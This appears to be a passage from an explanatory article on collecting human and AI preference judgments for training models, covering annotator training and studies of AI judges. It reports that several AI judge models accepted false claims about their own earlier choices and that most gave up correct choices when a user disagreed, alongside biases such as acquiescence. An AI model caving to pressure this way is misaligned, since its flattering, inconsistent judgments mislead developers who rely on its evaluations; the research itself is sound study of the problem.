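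Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game that involved chance, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping to make them consider where the vehicle ended up. The question significantly moved them towards judging the quality of the decisions instead.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their method changes how people express their preferences but not the preferences themselves. This is a reasonable description within the game, because the researchers had taught everyone what each coin and move was worth. But someone's values might change if a developer trained them to judge advice about abortion by a particular rule. The experiment couldn't test this because it involved no such values to measure before and after.

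Even if training didn't change people's values, it could still distort the data. An annotator who prefers a gentle answer but has learned to reward the most efficient one will produce labels that fit the algorithm well but misrepresent the annotator's own preference. Training makes more sense when the developer has a definite goal and wants people to apply it correctly, much as letting interviewers clarify a question helps respondents apply the survey's definition of a term like "furniture".

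### Replacing people with AI judges

AI judges don't need pay or get bored, and a developer can run them on millions of comparisons. Wu tested whether they would stand by their choices more reliably than the human annotators, who had missed 91% of swaps. Each of fifteen models, from eight developers, compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other response ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate.

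Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. The models had an easier task than the people because their original choice and explanation were still in the conversation. When Wu had them state a choice without an explanation, four models accepted significantly more false statements. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

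In another test, Wu correctly stated which response the model had chosen but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models tested without a procedural error, the median rate of giving in was 91%. So most models could tell what they had chosen, but they abandoned it when someone disagreed.

This 91% isn't comparable to the 91% for people, because nobody had pressured the people to change their minds. It also isn't an error rate for ordinary AI judging, in which the model usually compares two responses once and nobody disputes the result. The finding matters more when the judge's instructions suggest which answer the developer hopes for. The fifteen models are older than today's leading ones, which may change their answers under pressure more or less often.

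AI judges share some of the biases that developers might hope to avoid by using them. Eckman and colleagues list acquiescence, social desirability bias and a preference for the first option. Developers can cancel out the preference for the first option by showing each pair in both orders. But using one judge for everything spreads its other biases across the whole dataset, as using a single AI interviewer does.

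Developers usually check AI judges by comparing their choices with people's. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that high agreement means little if the people had no real preference. If annotators chose longer answers because they were tired, an AI judge that also favours long answers will agree with them and look accurate.
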